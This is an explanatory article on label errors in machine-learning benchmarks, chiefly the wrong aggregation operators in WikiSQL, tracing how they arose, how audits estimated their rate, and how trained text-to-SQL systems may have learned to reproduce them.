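# Label errors in benchmark datasets and their effect on trained models

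## What are label errors, and how do they enter a benchmark?

A label error is an example in a dataset whose recorded answer is wrong, such as a photograph of a coyote labeled "dog" or a question that asks for a place but has a year as its answer. Researchers use these datasets to train machine learning models and to compare them, and a dataset that a field has adopted for comparison is called a benchmark. Errors can harm both uses, because models learn from the recorded answers and evaluators score models against them.

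In supervised learning, an algorithm receives pairs of an instance and a label, such as images marked "cat" or "dog", and has to find a function that approximates the relation between the two (Diochnos, 2026, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*). Developers divide the pairs into a training set, from which the algorithm learns, and a test set, which they hold back until the model is finished. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the model's output matches the recorded label. This recorded label is called the gold label, even when it is wrong.

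### One example, from table to score

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. It is a kind of semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal expression that a machine can run. *A Comprehensive Exploration on WikiSQL with Table-Aware Word Contextualization* (Hwang, Yim and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the task with a table of golfers from WikiSQL, a dataset that Zhong, Xiong and Socher built from Wikipedia tables (*Seq2SQL*, 2017).

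| Country | Player | Winnings ($) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Ernie Els | 289,333 | 2067 |
| South Africa | Rory Sabbatini | 4,760,000 | 3400 |
| South Korea | K.J. Choi | 756,000 | 5400 |
| United States | Mark Calcavecchia | 289,333 | 2067 |
| United States | Steve Stricker | 1,260,000 | 9000 |

The question is "What is the points of South Korea player?" and the gold query, SELECT Points WHERE Country = South Korea, returns 5400. The model receives the question and the column headings, but not the cells, and has to write the query by choosing a column to return, the conditions that select the rows, and an aggregation operator. The operator determines whether the database returns the values as they are or their maximum, minimum, count, sum or average, and the right choice for this question is no operator.

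Zhong and colleagues score predictions in two ways. Logical form accuracy is the share of predicted queries identical to the gold query, and execution accuracy is the share that return the same result as the gold query. Both have known defects. Logical form accuracy marks some correct queries as wrong. For example, a query for males over 18 works equally well with the age condition before or after the gender condition, but only one order matches the gold query exactly. (Hwang and colleagues ignore the order of conditions for this reason.) Execution accuracy misses some real mistakes. The golf table has one South Korean row, so a query that wrongly takes the maximum, sum or average of Points still returns 5400. The two scores can differ widely. In the results that Hwang and colleagues list for WikiSQL's test set, a system called IncSQL has a logical form accuracy of 49.9% and an execution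 accuracy of 83.7%.

Both measures score a prediction against the gold query. If the gold query in the example included MAX by mistake, a correct prediction would fail on logical form but pass on execution. If the question were about South Africa, which has two players, the same mistake would make a correct prediction fail on both measures.

### Wrong labels and things that resemble them

Published audits, in which experts or software check a dataset's labels, often report one figure for several different faults. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that helps to separate them. Let f(q, D, K) be the set of all queries that correctly answer a question q on a database D, given any background knowledge K that comes with the question. A gold query, the one the benchmark treats as correct, is a label error when it is not in this set.

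In the simplest case, the question is sound but its gold query is wrong. Wretblad, Riseby and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, give an example from BIRD, a benchmark with larger and messier databases than WikiSQL's. The gold query links bank clients to accounts by district, but many clients and accounts share a district, so it assigns accounts to the wrong people. The database contains the correct links, so an expert can write the correct query.

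A question is ambiguous if two or more SQL queries are valid answers to it but are not equivalent. Sullutrone and colleagues give the example "List recent courses", asked of a university database where nothing defines "recent". The gold query may be a valid reading of such a question, but the evaluator marks every other valid reading wrong. Similar cases occur outside SQL. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) distinguish annotation errors, where someone chose a label for an invalid reason, from human label variation, where annotators chose different labels for valid reasons.

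A question is unanswerable when f is empty. One BIRD question asks for the accounts of the clients who are youngest and have the highest average salary, but Wretblad and colleagues point out that the database has no salaries for individual clients. Any gold query for this question is a label error by definition. No better query exists, so the only fix is to rewrite or drop the question.

Some inputs are noisy but have correct labels. The question about the South Korean golfer is ungrammatical, but its gold query is right. Wretblad and colleagues argue that such questions are not necessarily a flaw in a benchmark, because real users write that way too. Table cells can also be noisy. Sabbatini's winnings seem to have an extra zero, since every other player in the table won about 140 dollars per point. A correct SQL query for the highest winnings would then return the wrong player.

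Researchers define label errors differently. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) counts an ambiguous question as an annotation error. Hwang and colleagues classify questions with several valid queries as "unanswerable", and Wretblad and colleagues use "noise" for both misspellings and wrong queries. Two audits of the same dataset can therefore report different error rates even if they find the same problems in every example.

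### The noise rate and the kinds of noise

Label noise is the label errors of a dataset taken together, and the noise rate is the share of examples that have one. Published estimates differ widely from one dataset to another: at least 6% for the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 52.8% for a subset of BIRD on Jin and Zhu's broad count. The rate alone leaves out how the errors fall. The usual classification comes from Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, who distinguish three cases:

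- Random noise strikes every example with the same probability, whatever its class or content.
- Class-dependent noise strikes some true classes more often than others.
- Input-dependent noise depends on the individual input as well, so that some examples of a class are more at risk than the rest.

Their own name for class-dependent noise is "noisy at random", which is confusing because such noise does not strike all classes equally.

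A table of conditional probabilities fully describes the first two cases. Each row is a true class, and its entries give the probability of each recorded class. The numbers below are invented for a dataset in which the true aggregation operator is none in 70% of questions, COUNT in 20% and MAX in 10%.

| Kind of noise | True operator | Recorded as none | Recorded as COUNT | Recorded as MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
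| Random | none | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Random | COUNT | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Random | MAX | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Class-dependent | none | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Class-dependent | COUNT | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Class-dependent | MAX | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

With random noise at rate p and n classes, the correct entry is 1 − p and each wrong entry is p/(n − 1), here 0.90 and 0.05. For class-dependent noise, the overall rate is the average of the rows' error probabilities, weighted by how common each class is: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.10. Both datasets have a noise rate of ten per cent, but in the one with class-dependent noise, 30 per cent of the COUNT questions have the wrong label. The rate would also be ten per cent if every MAX question were mislabelled and all the others were right. Frénay and Verleysen point out that a low overall rate does not guarantee that the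 labels of a rare class carry any information.

Such a table cannot capture input-dependent noise. Suppose annotators always label COUNT correctly when a question begins "how many" and always get it wrong when the question asks for "the number of". If the latter wording makes up 30% of COUNT questions, the COUNT row is the same as before, even though all the errors are now in questions with that wording. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) tests only the other two kinds of noise, partly because input-dependent noise is complex to generate.

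### Where the errors come from

Some label errors arise because crowd workers misread the question. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied the answers for WebQSP, a set of questions about facts in a knowledge base. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that the recorded answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005, presumably because someone read "where" as "when". The design of a task can also invite mistakes. ImageNet's annotators saw a picture with one proposed label and had to judge whether it applied, which is a leading question. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that when annotators were asked the same question about other labels, they accepted another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of images. Adding workers only partly solves the problem. *Doomed to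 Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) cites a finding that on fine-grained categories one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels.

Templates can introduce label errors. In WikiSQL, a template turned randomly generated queries into crude questions, which crowd workers then paraphrased. One example uses a table of players drafted by Canadian Football League teams. The question is how many teams are from York College, and the gold query counts the entries in the team column where the college is York. This counts players, so the result, 2, is correct only because York's two players joined different teams. If both had joined Calgary, the query would still return 2, but the correct answer would be 1.

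Annotators may also lack domain knowledge. In Formula 1 results, the status "+1 Lap" means that a driver finished the race one lap behind the leader. Jin and Zhu found five BIRD questions whose gold queries do not count such drivers as finishers.

Finally, labels can come from a model. Dynamic-KGQA used language models to generate questions and answers from a knowledge base. One question asks for an American actress known for a film in which she also acted, and the only recorded answer is Lindsay Lohan. Checks help but do not remove the problem. Models also wrote the gold queries of ABISS, which passed up to ten validation stages, and an expert review of a sample found 83.1% of the SQL correct. Models can distort labels even where people make the final choice. If annotators see only the candidates that a model has selected as plausible, they cannot record the others, an effect that *ECCV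 Caption* (2022) calls model bias.

Some labels go wrong with nobody at fault. WebQSP still gives Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru.

These origins produce different kinds of noise. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) classes crowd workers' random slips as random noise, which is probably easy to fix, and examples that people find hard as input-dependent noise, which seems harder to fix. Errors from ignorance of a domain belong with input-dependent noise. An annotator who misunderstands "+1 Lap" gets every question that depends on it wrong in the same way, and a model could learn the mistake as if it were a rule.

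### Wrong in training, wrong in testing

A wrong training label can change the model, whereas a wrong test label changes only the model's score. The two can occur separately and call for different remedies. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, observe that research on noisy labels has mostly concerned training sets, while people tend to take test labels as correct. They recommend putting the better labels in the test set if the budget cannot cover both sets.

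Diochnos distinguishes a model's risk, which is its error rate against the truth, from its disagreement rate, which is its error rate against labels that may be faulty. If there are two classes and each label is flipped at random with probability p, a model with risk r has an expected disagreement rate of p + (1 − 2p)r. At p = 0.10, a model that is truly wrong 5% of the time appears wrong 14% of the time, and one that is truly wrong 10% of the time appears wrong 18% of the time. The noise lowers both scores and narrows the gap from 5 points to 4, but on average the better model still scores higher.

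That reassurance depends on the test errors being unrelated to the models' own mistakes, and the way people build benchmarks tends to break this condition. They usually collect one pool of examples and split it at random. Zhong and colleagues put each WikiSQL table in only one part of the split, so models never see test tables in training, but the same templates and crowdsourcing procedure produced every part. If the procedure introduces a systematic error, training and test labels share it, and a model that learns the error scores higher.

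Jin and Zhu re-scored systems on corrected BIRD questions. In two of the questions, the annotators had left out DISTINCT, the keyword that stops a count from including duplicates. A system called CHESS was marked wrong on both under the original gold queries, while SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model, omitted the keyword too and passed. After the correction, CHESS passed and SFT CodeS-15B failed. The natural explanation is that the model learned the omission from its training data, but Jin and Zhu do not trace it there. Northcutt and colleagues found a related pattern in image classification, where larger models matched the wrong test labels more often than smaller ones did. They also leave the cause open.

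Splitting the data by annotator can reduce what the training and test sets have in common. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) did this with language datasets, testing models on examples from annotators whose work was not in the training set. Such a split keeps the two sets from sharing an individual annotator's habits, but they can still share the effects of a template or instruction sheet that every annotator used.

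## Where does the ten per cent figure for WikiSQL come from?

Later papers put the share of wrong aggregation operators in WikiSQL at up to 10% and credit the figure to Hwang and colleagues, whose paper does not contain it. Hwang and colleagues published an audit of 100 questions that implies a rate of about 8%. Most of the errors they found come from how Zhong and colleagues built the dataset.

### From random query to question

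Zhong and colleagues built WikiSQL by starting with queries rather than questions. They took tables from Wikipedia, discarded those with fewer than five rows or columns, and had a program generate six random queries for each remaining table. The program picked a column to return, an operator and some conditions. Any column could get COUNT or no operator, and a column of numbers could also get MAX or MIN, although the released data also contain SUM and AVG. The program kept a query only if it returned something, and it removed any condition that didn't change the result.

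A template turned the query into a crude question, and a crowd worker paraphrased it. Two other workers then judged whether the paraphrase meant the same as the template question, and one approval was enough for it to pass. Zhong and colleagues also discarded paraphrases within ten single-character edits of the template question, which probably encouraged workers to reword freely. The finished dataset has 80,654 questions on 24,241 tables.

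The gold query therefore existed before the final question, and it fits the template question by construction. A label error arises when the paraphrase changes the meaning of the template question. Hwang and colleagues attribute these changes to a process that ignored what the tables contain, which is a slight overstatement, because the workers who wrote the paraphrases saw the first four rows of the table. But the verifiers only compared one question with another, and Zhong and colleagues describe no step in which anyone checked the query's result against the final question.

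One of WikiSQL's tables lists television episodes and has a column headed "U.S. viewers (millions)". The program happened to combine this column with COUNT and the condition that the title is "Buzzkill". COUNT returns a number of rows, so the query finds how many viewing figures the table holds for that episode. The paraphrase, "How many millions of U.S. viewers watched the episode 'Buzzkill'?", reads as a question about the size of the audience. The gold query returns 1, but the answer in the table is 13.13. "How many" can refer to either a count of rows or a quantity in a cell, so a worker could easily confuse the two without noticing.

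MAX, MIN, SUM and AVG probably go wrong for a different reason. A random condition often selects a single row, so these operators have nothing to combine. The gold query for "What year was mcmahon stadium founded?" takes the maximum of one founding year. A faithful paraphrase would have asked for the latest year in which the stadium was founded, and the worker presumably dropped "latest" because it sounded odd. The mistake is harmless here because the query still returns 1966, but for "How many attended the game at Arden Street Oval?", the gold query averages one attendance figure and returns 15, although the cell reads 15,000. This is probably because the database stores the figure as text and stops reading at the comma.

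### The audit of 100 questions

Hwang and colleagues tested their parser, SQLova, on the 8,421 questions of WikiSQL's development set, which researchers use to check a model while building it. SQLova's query differed from the gold query on 1,533 of them. Hwang and colleagues drew 100 of these mismatches at random and classified them by hand.

They set 26 aside as unanswerable, meaning nobody could write the right query from the question and the table's headings alone. In 21 of these, the headings do not contain the information needed. For example, "What position does the player from arkansas play?" goes with a table that has columns called "From" and "School/Country". The gold query uses "School/Country" and finds the player, so the label is correct, but a model that cannot see the cells has to guess. Of the other five, three have several valid queries, one is ambiguous, and one needs a nested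 query, which WikiSQL's format cannot express.

For the remaining 74 questions, Hwang and colleagues judged both queries:

| | Gold query right | Gold query wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLova right | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| SQLova wrong | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| Total | 25 | 49 | 74 |

Of the 49 wrong gold queries, 45 had the wrong aggregation operator, two returned the wrong column and two had a wrong condition. Nearly all of the 45 had an operator that the question did not call for. SQLova was right in 41 of the 49 cases, so 41 of the 100 apparent failures were correct predictions. Hwang and colleagues concluded that published WikiSQL scores were too low, and that accuracy near 90% might be close to the best a model could reach without seeing the tables' contents.

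Many of these errors don't change the answer. Hwang and colleagues list all 100 cases in an appendix, and in at least 20 of the 49 with a wrong gold query, that query and SQLova's return the same result. The McMahon Stadium query counts as a label error only if a query has to express the question's meaning, not just return the right value. Hwang and colleagues applied this stricter test. They classified the cases themselves and report no measure of agreement between judges.

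### From 45 cases to a rate

Hwang and colleagues do not convert these counts into an error rate for the dataset, but it can be estimated from them. SQLova's query differed from the gold query on 1,533 of 8,421 questions, or 18.2%. Wrong operators account for 45% of the sampled mismatches, which would be 8.2% of all questions, or about 690. Including wrong columns and conditions raises the rate to 8.9%. If only about half of the errors change the result, the share of questions with a wrong recorded answer is closer to 5%.

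With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval around 45% is wide, from about 35% to 55%, which puts the rate of wrong operators between roughly 6% and 10%.

That margin covers only sampling error. A larger uncertainty comes from the 6,888 questions on which SQLova matched the gold query, because Hwang and colleagues sampled none of them. Some of those gold queries may have had the wrong operator, and SQLova, which had trained on labels with the same flaws, could have chosen the same wrong one. Such a question would have counted as a success and been left out of the audit.

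One such case did get into the sample. The question asks for the total number of offensive rebounds by certain basketball players, but the gold query uses COUNT, which gives the number of players. SQLova also chose COUNT, and the question was a mismatch only because SQLova got the column wrong as well. One case is too few to estimate how often this happens, but if SQLova repeated a wrong operator in 2% of the matching questions, the overall error rate would be 9.8%, and at 5% it would be 12.3%. The 8.2% is best read as an estimate of the errors that SQLova did not reproduce, and so as a low estimate of all errors.

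### How 8% became "up to 10%"

In *Mention Extraction and Linking for SQL Query Generation*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2020) wrote that WikiSQL's aggregation annotations "have up to 10% of errors", attributing this to the findings of Hwang and colleagues. They were explaining why their system did worse on the aggregation operator than on other parts of the query. Hui, Shi and colleagues (2021) repeat the phrase with the same citation in *Improving Text-to-SQL with Schema Dependency Learning*. Neither group explains how it arrived at the number.

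Hwang and colleagues use 10% once, for the sample size in a test of human performance. The error rate most likely comes from a different number in their paper. SQLova matched the gold query's operator on 90.5% of development questions, while it scored about 95% or more on every other part of the query. Hwang and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to wrong labels. A reader who attributed all the mismatches to wrong labels would get an error rate of 9.5%, which could fairly be rounded to "up to 10%".

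The 9.5% figure is the share of questions on which the model and the label disagree about the operator. Despite the words "up to", it is not a ceiling on label errors, because it leaves out wrong labels that the model has learned to predict. The share can also shrink without any change to the labels. For example, Ma and colleagues raised their system's agreement with the gold operators by four points with rules they extracted from the training data.

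Results from other models give some indirect support for a rate near ten per cent. *SeaD* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares six systems on WikiSQL's test set. All six score between 90.6% and 91.7% on the aggregation operator and at least 94% on every other part of the query. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower aggregation scores to annotation noise but give no error rate. If about 9% of the labelled operators were wrong in ways that nobody could predict from the question, one would expect scores to level off at about 91%. However, ambiguous questions would also produce a plateau, and errors that all six systems had learned would not show up in it.

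### The human test

Hwang and colleagues based their 10% figure on 1,551 random questions from the test set. They gave the questions to 246 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, all US residents with long records of accepted work. Each worker saw a question and the full table, and had to copy the answer from the table, compute it, or report that there was none. The workers got 88.3% right, a score that corresponds to execution accuracy because they wrote no SQL. On the same questions, SQLova scored 86.8%, or 91.0% with execution-guided decoding, which runs candidate queries during generation and discards those that fail or return nothing.

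The workers' 11.7% failure rate mostly reflects human error and is not another estimate of the noise, because Hwang and colleagues corrected errors in the gold answers by hand before they scored the workers. Workers picked the wrong column, for instance, or read "and" as "or" when a question had several conditions.

The correction also complicates the claim that SQLova outperformed people. Hwang and colleagues mention corrected answers only for the workers' score. If they scored SQLova against the original answers, which contain more mistakes, the two percentages are not directly comparable, and SQLova's real lead would be larger than the published one.

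They do not report how many gold answers they corrected. That number would have been a second estimate of WikiSQL's error rate, and a better one in an important respect, because the workers had not trained on WikiSQL's labels and had no reason to repeat the mistakes in them.

### Has anyone else counted?

Several later groups came across the same errors, but none of them counted the wrong operators in a random sample of WikiSQL's questions. Li, Keller and colleagues (2020), in *SeqGenSQL*, sorted their own model's mistakes on the development set and found that the aggregation operator was the largest category, with 396 cases, or 4.7% of the questions. They did not check how many of these came from wrong labels, but they give one example of a gold query that does not fit its question. The question is "Which places have points larger than 10?", and the gold query returns the lowest number of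 points among places above 10.

*ColloQL* (2020) provides the clearest outside confirmation of how the errors arise. For this project on short, search-style questions, annotators condensed WikiSQL questions into simpler ones. One of the researchers checked 16 of the 400 new questions and found faults in four. At least two of the faults came from WikiSQL itself. One original paraphrase had treated the year in which something was acquired as a quantity, and another had mistaken a column with the number of finalists for a score. This sample cannot be used to estimate WikiSQL's error rate because it is small and the questions had been rewritten.

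In *LLMSQL*, the most thorough revision of WikiSQL, Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues (2025) repaired other faults across the whole dataset but left wrong aggregation operators uncorrected because they found them too hard to detect automatically. They give an example of a wrong operator but no count. Their paper does contain the figure 10.00%, in a table broken down by aggregation operator, so it is easy to mistake for the rate of wrong operators. It is the share of queries that match no rows in the table they query.

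A proper count would not take much work. Someone would have to read a random sample of questions, including those on which models agree with the gold query, and check each operator against the question and the table. A sample of 400 questions would be enough to estimate a rate near 10% to within about three percentage points.

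## What did models trained on WikiSQL learn from its wrong labels?

An audit that checks only the questions where a model disagrees with the label misses the wrong operators that the model has learned to repeat. Later WikiSQL systems provide some evidence that models can learn such errors. In 2019 and 2020, several systems matched the dataset's aggregation operators on about 91% of test questions but did not improve further. Ma and colleagues then reached 94.7% by adding a set of simple rules. That gain is hard to explain unless some of the wrong labels follow the wording of the questions, so that a system can learn to predict them.

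### The plateau

SQLova and its successors use a separate classifier to predict each part of a query. The operator classifier takes the question and the chosen column, assigns a probability to each possible operator, including "none", and outputs the most probable one. Training raises the probability of the operator in the gold query, even when that operator is wrong.

He, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *X-SQL*, also gave this classifier the column's data type, because an operator like MIN does not suit a column of text. Lyu, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Ranking Network for Text-to-SQL*, built HydraNet, which reads the question together with one column at a time. SDSQL, the system of Hui and colleagues, has an extra training task that links words in the question to column names. These are the scores of the four systems on the test set, in per cent:

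| Part of the query | SQLova | X-SQL | HydraNet | SDSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column returned | 96.8 | 97.2 | 97.6 | 97.3 |
| Operator | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| Number of conditions | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Condition columns | 94.3 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 98.1 |
| Comparison signs | 97.3 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| Condition values | 95.4 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 98.3 |

SDSQL improved on SQLova by 3.8 points for condition columns but only 0.3 points for the aggregation operator. Execution-guided decoding raised HydraNet's score on condition columns from 95.3% to 97.2% but left its operator score at 91.4%. This makes sense because a query with a condition on the wrong column often returns nothing, so the decoder discards it, whereas a query with the wrong operator usually runs and returns a value.

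### Rules mined from the training data

Ma and colleagues instead built a system, which later papers call IESQL, that tags the words of the question with the roles they play in the query. One question, for example, asks for the total sum of a swimmer's 50-metre splits in lanes above 8, so the system should tag "sum" as the operator and "lanes above 8" as a condition. It was least accurate on the operator, at 90.7%.

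Ma and colleagues suggested two reasons. First, they thought a single tagger with many tasks would be harder to fit to the wrong labels than a dedicated classifier. Second, some operators correspond to no particular word. For example, the gold query for the founding year of McMahon Stadium takes a maximum, but no word in the question could be tagged MAX.

They therefore corrected the tagger's output with rules of the form "change operator x to operator y if these words occur in the question". They found the rules with transformation-based learning, an algorithm that Eric Brill described in 1995. It compares a system's predictions on the training data with the recorded labels, picks the rule that removes the most disagreements, applies it, and repeats. Because the algorithm measures success only by agreement with the labels, a rule that reproduces a common labelling error can rank as high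 as one that corrects a real mistake.

The rules had a large effect on the test scores:

| Measure | Without rules (%) | With rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accuracy | 90.7 | 94.7 |
| Logical form accuracy | 81.1 | 84.6 |
| Execution accuracy | 86.5 | 88.8 |
| Logical form accuracy, execution-guided | 85.6 | 87.8 |
| Execution accuracy, execution-guided | 91.2 | 92.5 |

Scores on the other parts of the query did not change, and the system took first place on the WikiSQL leaderboard. Without execution guidance, logical form accuracy rose by 3.5 points but execution accuracy rose by only 2.3. About a third of the gain in exact matches therefore did not produce more correct answers. This would be expected if some rules added a MAX or MIN to queries that select a single row, where it does not change the answer.

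### "Fitting the flawed annotations"

Hui and colleagues judged that this technique amounts to "fitting the flawed annotations" and that real text-to-SQL work does not need it, but they added similar rules to SDSQL for a fair comparison with IESQL. With the rules and execution guidance, SDSQL scored higher than IESQL on execution accuracy (92.7% to 92.5%) but lower on logical form accuracy (87.0% to 87.8%).

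Hui and colleagues base their verdict on the "up to 10%" figure and did not examine which predictions the rules had changed. Their own result also fits the verdict less well than one might expect. The rules raised SDSQL's logical form accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.2 for IESQL under the same conditions. The two systems started with almost the same operator accuracy, so SDSQL should have gained about as much if the rules simply exploited predictable label errors. They may have used fewer or weaker rules, since they say only that they added "some". The 94.7% figure comes from one group and one system.

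Xu and colleagues got the same small improvement as SDSQL without any rules, by dropping the operator from candidate queries while testing them against the database. If the operator is kept, a candidate with a wrong condition can pass the test, because COUNT returns 0 when no rows match, and 0 is not an empty result. The change raised their logical form accuracy from 87.1% to 87.5%. Dropping the operator presumably helps by fixing conditions, so a gain of that size is weak evidence about whether a system has learned wrong operators.

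### Are the errors predictable?

The jump to 94.7% can be compared with the highest score possible if the wrong labels were unpredictable. Suppose a share e of the operator labels is wrong and nothing in the question or the table's headings indicates which ones. A system that always chose the right operator would match only the correct labels and score 1 − e. This ceiling would be 91.8% at the 8.2% error rate that the SQLova audit implies, and 90% at a 10% error rate. Guessing could not raise the score, because to match a wrong MAX label, a system would also have to output MAX for similar questions with correct labels, and it would lose more matches than it gained.

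A model can therefore score 94.7% only if at most 5.3% of the labels are wrong in unpredictable ways. Either the errors are partly predictable, or there are fewer of them than the audit reported.

For this explanation to hold, the audit would have to be far off. A rate of 5.3% corresponds to about 29 wrong operators per 100 mismatches, but Hwang and colleagues found 45. If the true share were 29%, a random sample of 100 would contain 45 or more less than once in a thousand times. The auditors could have been too strict, since they counted a needless MAX as an error even when it did not change the result. But judging those labels more leniently would not support the explanation, because a system must still output the needless MAX to be marked correct on the operator, and the question gives it no reason to.

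Duplicate questions are too rare to be the explanation either, although a system could memorise a wrong label in training and repeat it on a duplicate in the test set. Pihulski and colleagues found only 324 duplicates among WikiSQL's 80,654 questions, or 0.4%.

The remaining explanation is that the errors are predictable. If 8.2% of the operators are wrong, IESQL with its rules must have matched the wrong label on at least 2.9% of test questions, or about a third of the errors. If 10% are wrong, it must have matched at least nearly half of them. These are minimums because they assume that IESQL made no mistakes of its own. In ten of the 100 audited cases, the gold query was right and SQLova chose a different operator, which corresponds to about 1.8% of all questions. If IESQL made such mistakes equally often, it matched more than half of the wrong labels, whether 8.2% or 10% of the operators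 are wrong.

The questions in the audit suggest how this could happen. About a third of the wrong operators are a COUNT that the question does not call for, and about half of those questions contain "how many", "how much" or "total". The gold query for "What is the total population in the city/town of Arendal?" counts the rows and returns 1, whereas SQLova added up the population column and got 39,826. The gold query probably confuses a number of rows with a quantity in a cell, as in the "Buzzkill" question. A rule that changed SUM to COUNT in questions containing "total" would match the gold query here and give the wrong answer.

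Other errors look impossible to predict. Two of the audited questions use the same table of Australian football matches, and each asks how many people were in the crowd at one match. Neither needs an operator, but one gold query has SUM and the other has MAX. At least 28 of the 45 wrong operators are a MIN, MAX, SUM or AVG of this kind, affecting about 5% of all questions. If none of these were predictable, a model could score at most about 95%, just above IESQL's score. An estimate from 28 cases could easily be off by a point or more, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it is consistent with many of the COUNT errors following the wording and most of the others not.

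### What the higher score meant

If this is right, part of IESQL's four-point gain comes from writing wrong queries that match wrong labels. A system that gives Arendal's population as 1 scores higher on both measures than one that gives 39,826, the answer a user would want, because the recorded answer comes from the incorrect gold query.

If the audit was badly wrong instead, the rules corrected real mistakes. The systems' own errors would then largely explain the plateau at 91%, and Hwang and colleagues would have been wrong to think that models were close to the best possible score. Some of the gain may well be real even if many labels are wrong, since Ma and colleagues had reason to think that their tagger missed operators that had no corresponding word in the question. But the tagger already matched the dedicated classifiers before the rules were added, so this weakness does not explain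 why it then beat them by more than three points.

A gain of four points on 15,878 test questions is about 635 questions. Reading the changed predictions for a hundred of them would be enough to show whether the rules mostly corrected mistakes or copied them, but neither Ma and colleagues nor Hui and colleagues report such a check.

SQLova, by contrast, wrote the correct query in 41 of the 49 cases in the audit where the gold query was wrong, although it had trained on labels with the same kinds of error. This can happen because a classifier tends to output the most common label for a given wording. Most questions that ask for a single attendance figure presumably have no operator in their gold query, so a few mistaken MINs and SUMs do not change the prediction. Hwang and colleagues took the result as a sign that most of the training labels were correct.

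But 41 out of 49 is little evidence of how well SQLova resisted label errors in general, because the audit left out any errors the model had learned to repeat. *ColloQL* provides weak evidence that models do learn such errors. Its system, tuned for accuracy on WikiSQL, made operator errors on newly written questions, and the paper attributes these partly to the noisy labels.

### After WikiSQL

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Each WikiSQL query uses only one table, and Pihulski and colleagues describe the dataset as largely abandoned. Researchers moved first to Spider, whose questions need several tables and nested queries, and then to BIRD and Spider 2.0. Jin, Zhu and colleagues compared several text-to-SQL leaderboards and found that BIRD's had the most methods, with 100. Gold queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, one version of Spider 2.0, average 161.8 words and symbols, against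 seven for the golf query from WikiSQL. The newer benchmarks still have label errors, and the 2026 paper *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* describes errors in both the training and the evaluation data of BIRD.

LLMSQL, a revision of WikiSQL by Pihulski and colleagues, still contains the wrong operators. Several small language models, with one to four billion parameters, scored above 90% for execution accuracy on LLMSQL after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific dataset. DeepSeek R1, with 685 billion parameters, scored 88.4% without fine-tuning. Pihulski and colleagues credit the small models' scores to a better grasp of the dataset's structures and conventions. Some of those conventions may be errors, because the training and test questions share the same faulty operators, and execution accuracy cannot distinguish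 learned errors from valid conventions. The comparison is also rough, because DeepSeek R1 answered a different sample of questions.

Developers still train on this data. *HybridResearcher* (2026) describes a system for research across databases and text. The system's training set includes 2,587 LLMSQL examples, and its developers kept only questions that a model had answered correctly at least once in several attempts. If "correctly" means matching the recorded answer, this filter removes many of the unpredictable errors but keeps those a model can reproduce.

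## Why do some wrong training labels change a model and others not?

Models trained on WikiSQL seem to have copied some of its wrong operators and ignored others. Whether a model copies an error depends mostly on the labels of similar questions. If many of them share the error, the model can learn it, but if the error is isolated, the correct labels usually outweigh it. However, large networks can also memorise isolated errors.

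### The noise matrix

Some question wordings leave the right operator uncertain. Suppose 60% of the questions with a certain wording need COUNT and the other 40% need no operator. A model learns from the recorded labels, in which annotators' mistakes have changed these proportions.

The conditional probabilities introduced earlier, with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded class, make up a noise matrix. Let t(i) be the true probability of class i for a given input, and M(i, j) the probability that an example of true class i has the recorded label j. With K classes, the probability of seeing label j is

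q(j) = t(1)·M(1, j) + t(2)·M(2, j) + … + t(K)·M(K, j)

The two invented matrices from before both have a noise rate of 10%. Applied to the uncertain wording, they give these proportions:

| Labels for this wording | none | COUNT | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Recorded, random noise | 39% | 56% | 5% |
| Recorded, class-dependent noise | 56% | 43.6% | 0.4% |

In the last row, 95% of the questions whose correct label is "none" keep that label, and 30% of the COUNT questions are mislabeled "none", so "none" makes up 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.56 of the recorded labels. An ideal learner, one with unlimited data that makes as few errors as possible on the recorded labels, outputs the most common label. Under random noise it still answers COUNT and is wrong on 40% of these questions, the lowest error rate possible. Under class-dependent noise it answers "none" and is wrong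 on 60%.

### When the most likely class changes

For random noise, the condition is simple. If α is the noise rate, the formula reduces to

q(k) = α/(K − 1) + [1 − αK/(K − 1)] · t(k)

The first term is the same for every class, so only the bracket can affect the order of the classes. When α is below (K − 1)/K, the bracket is positive, and the class with the highest true probability also has the highest recorded probability. This limit is 50% for two classes, 83% for WikiSQL's six operators and 90% for ten classes. At the limit, every label is equally likely whatever the input, so the labels carry no information.

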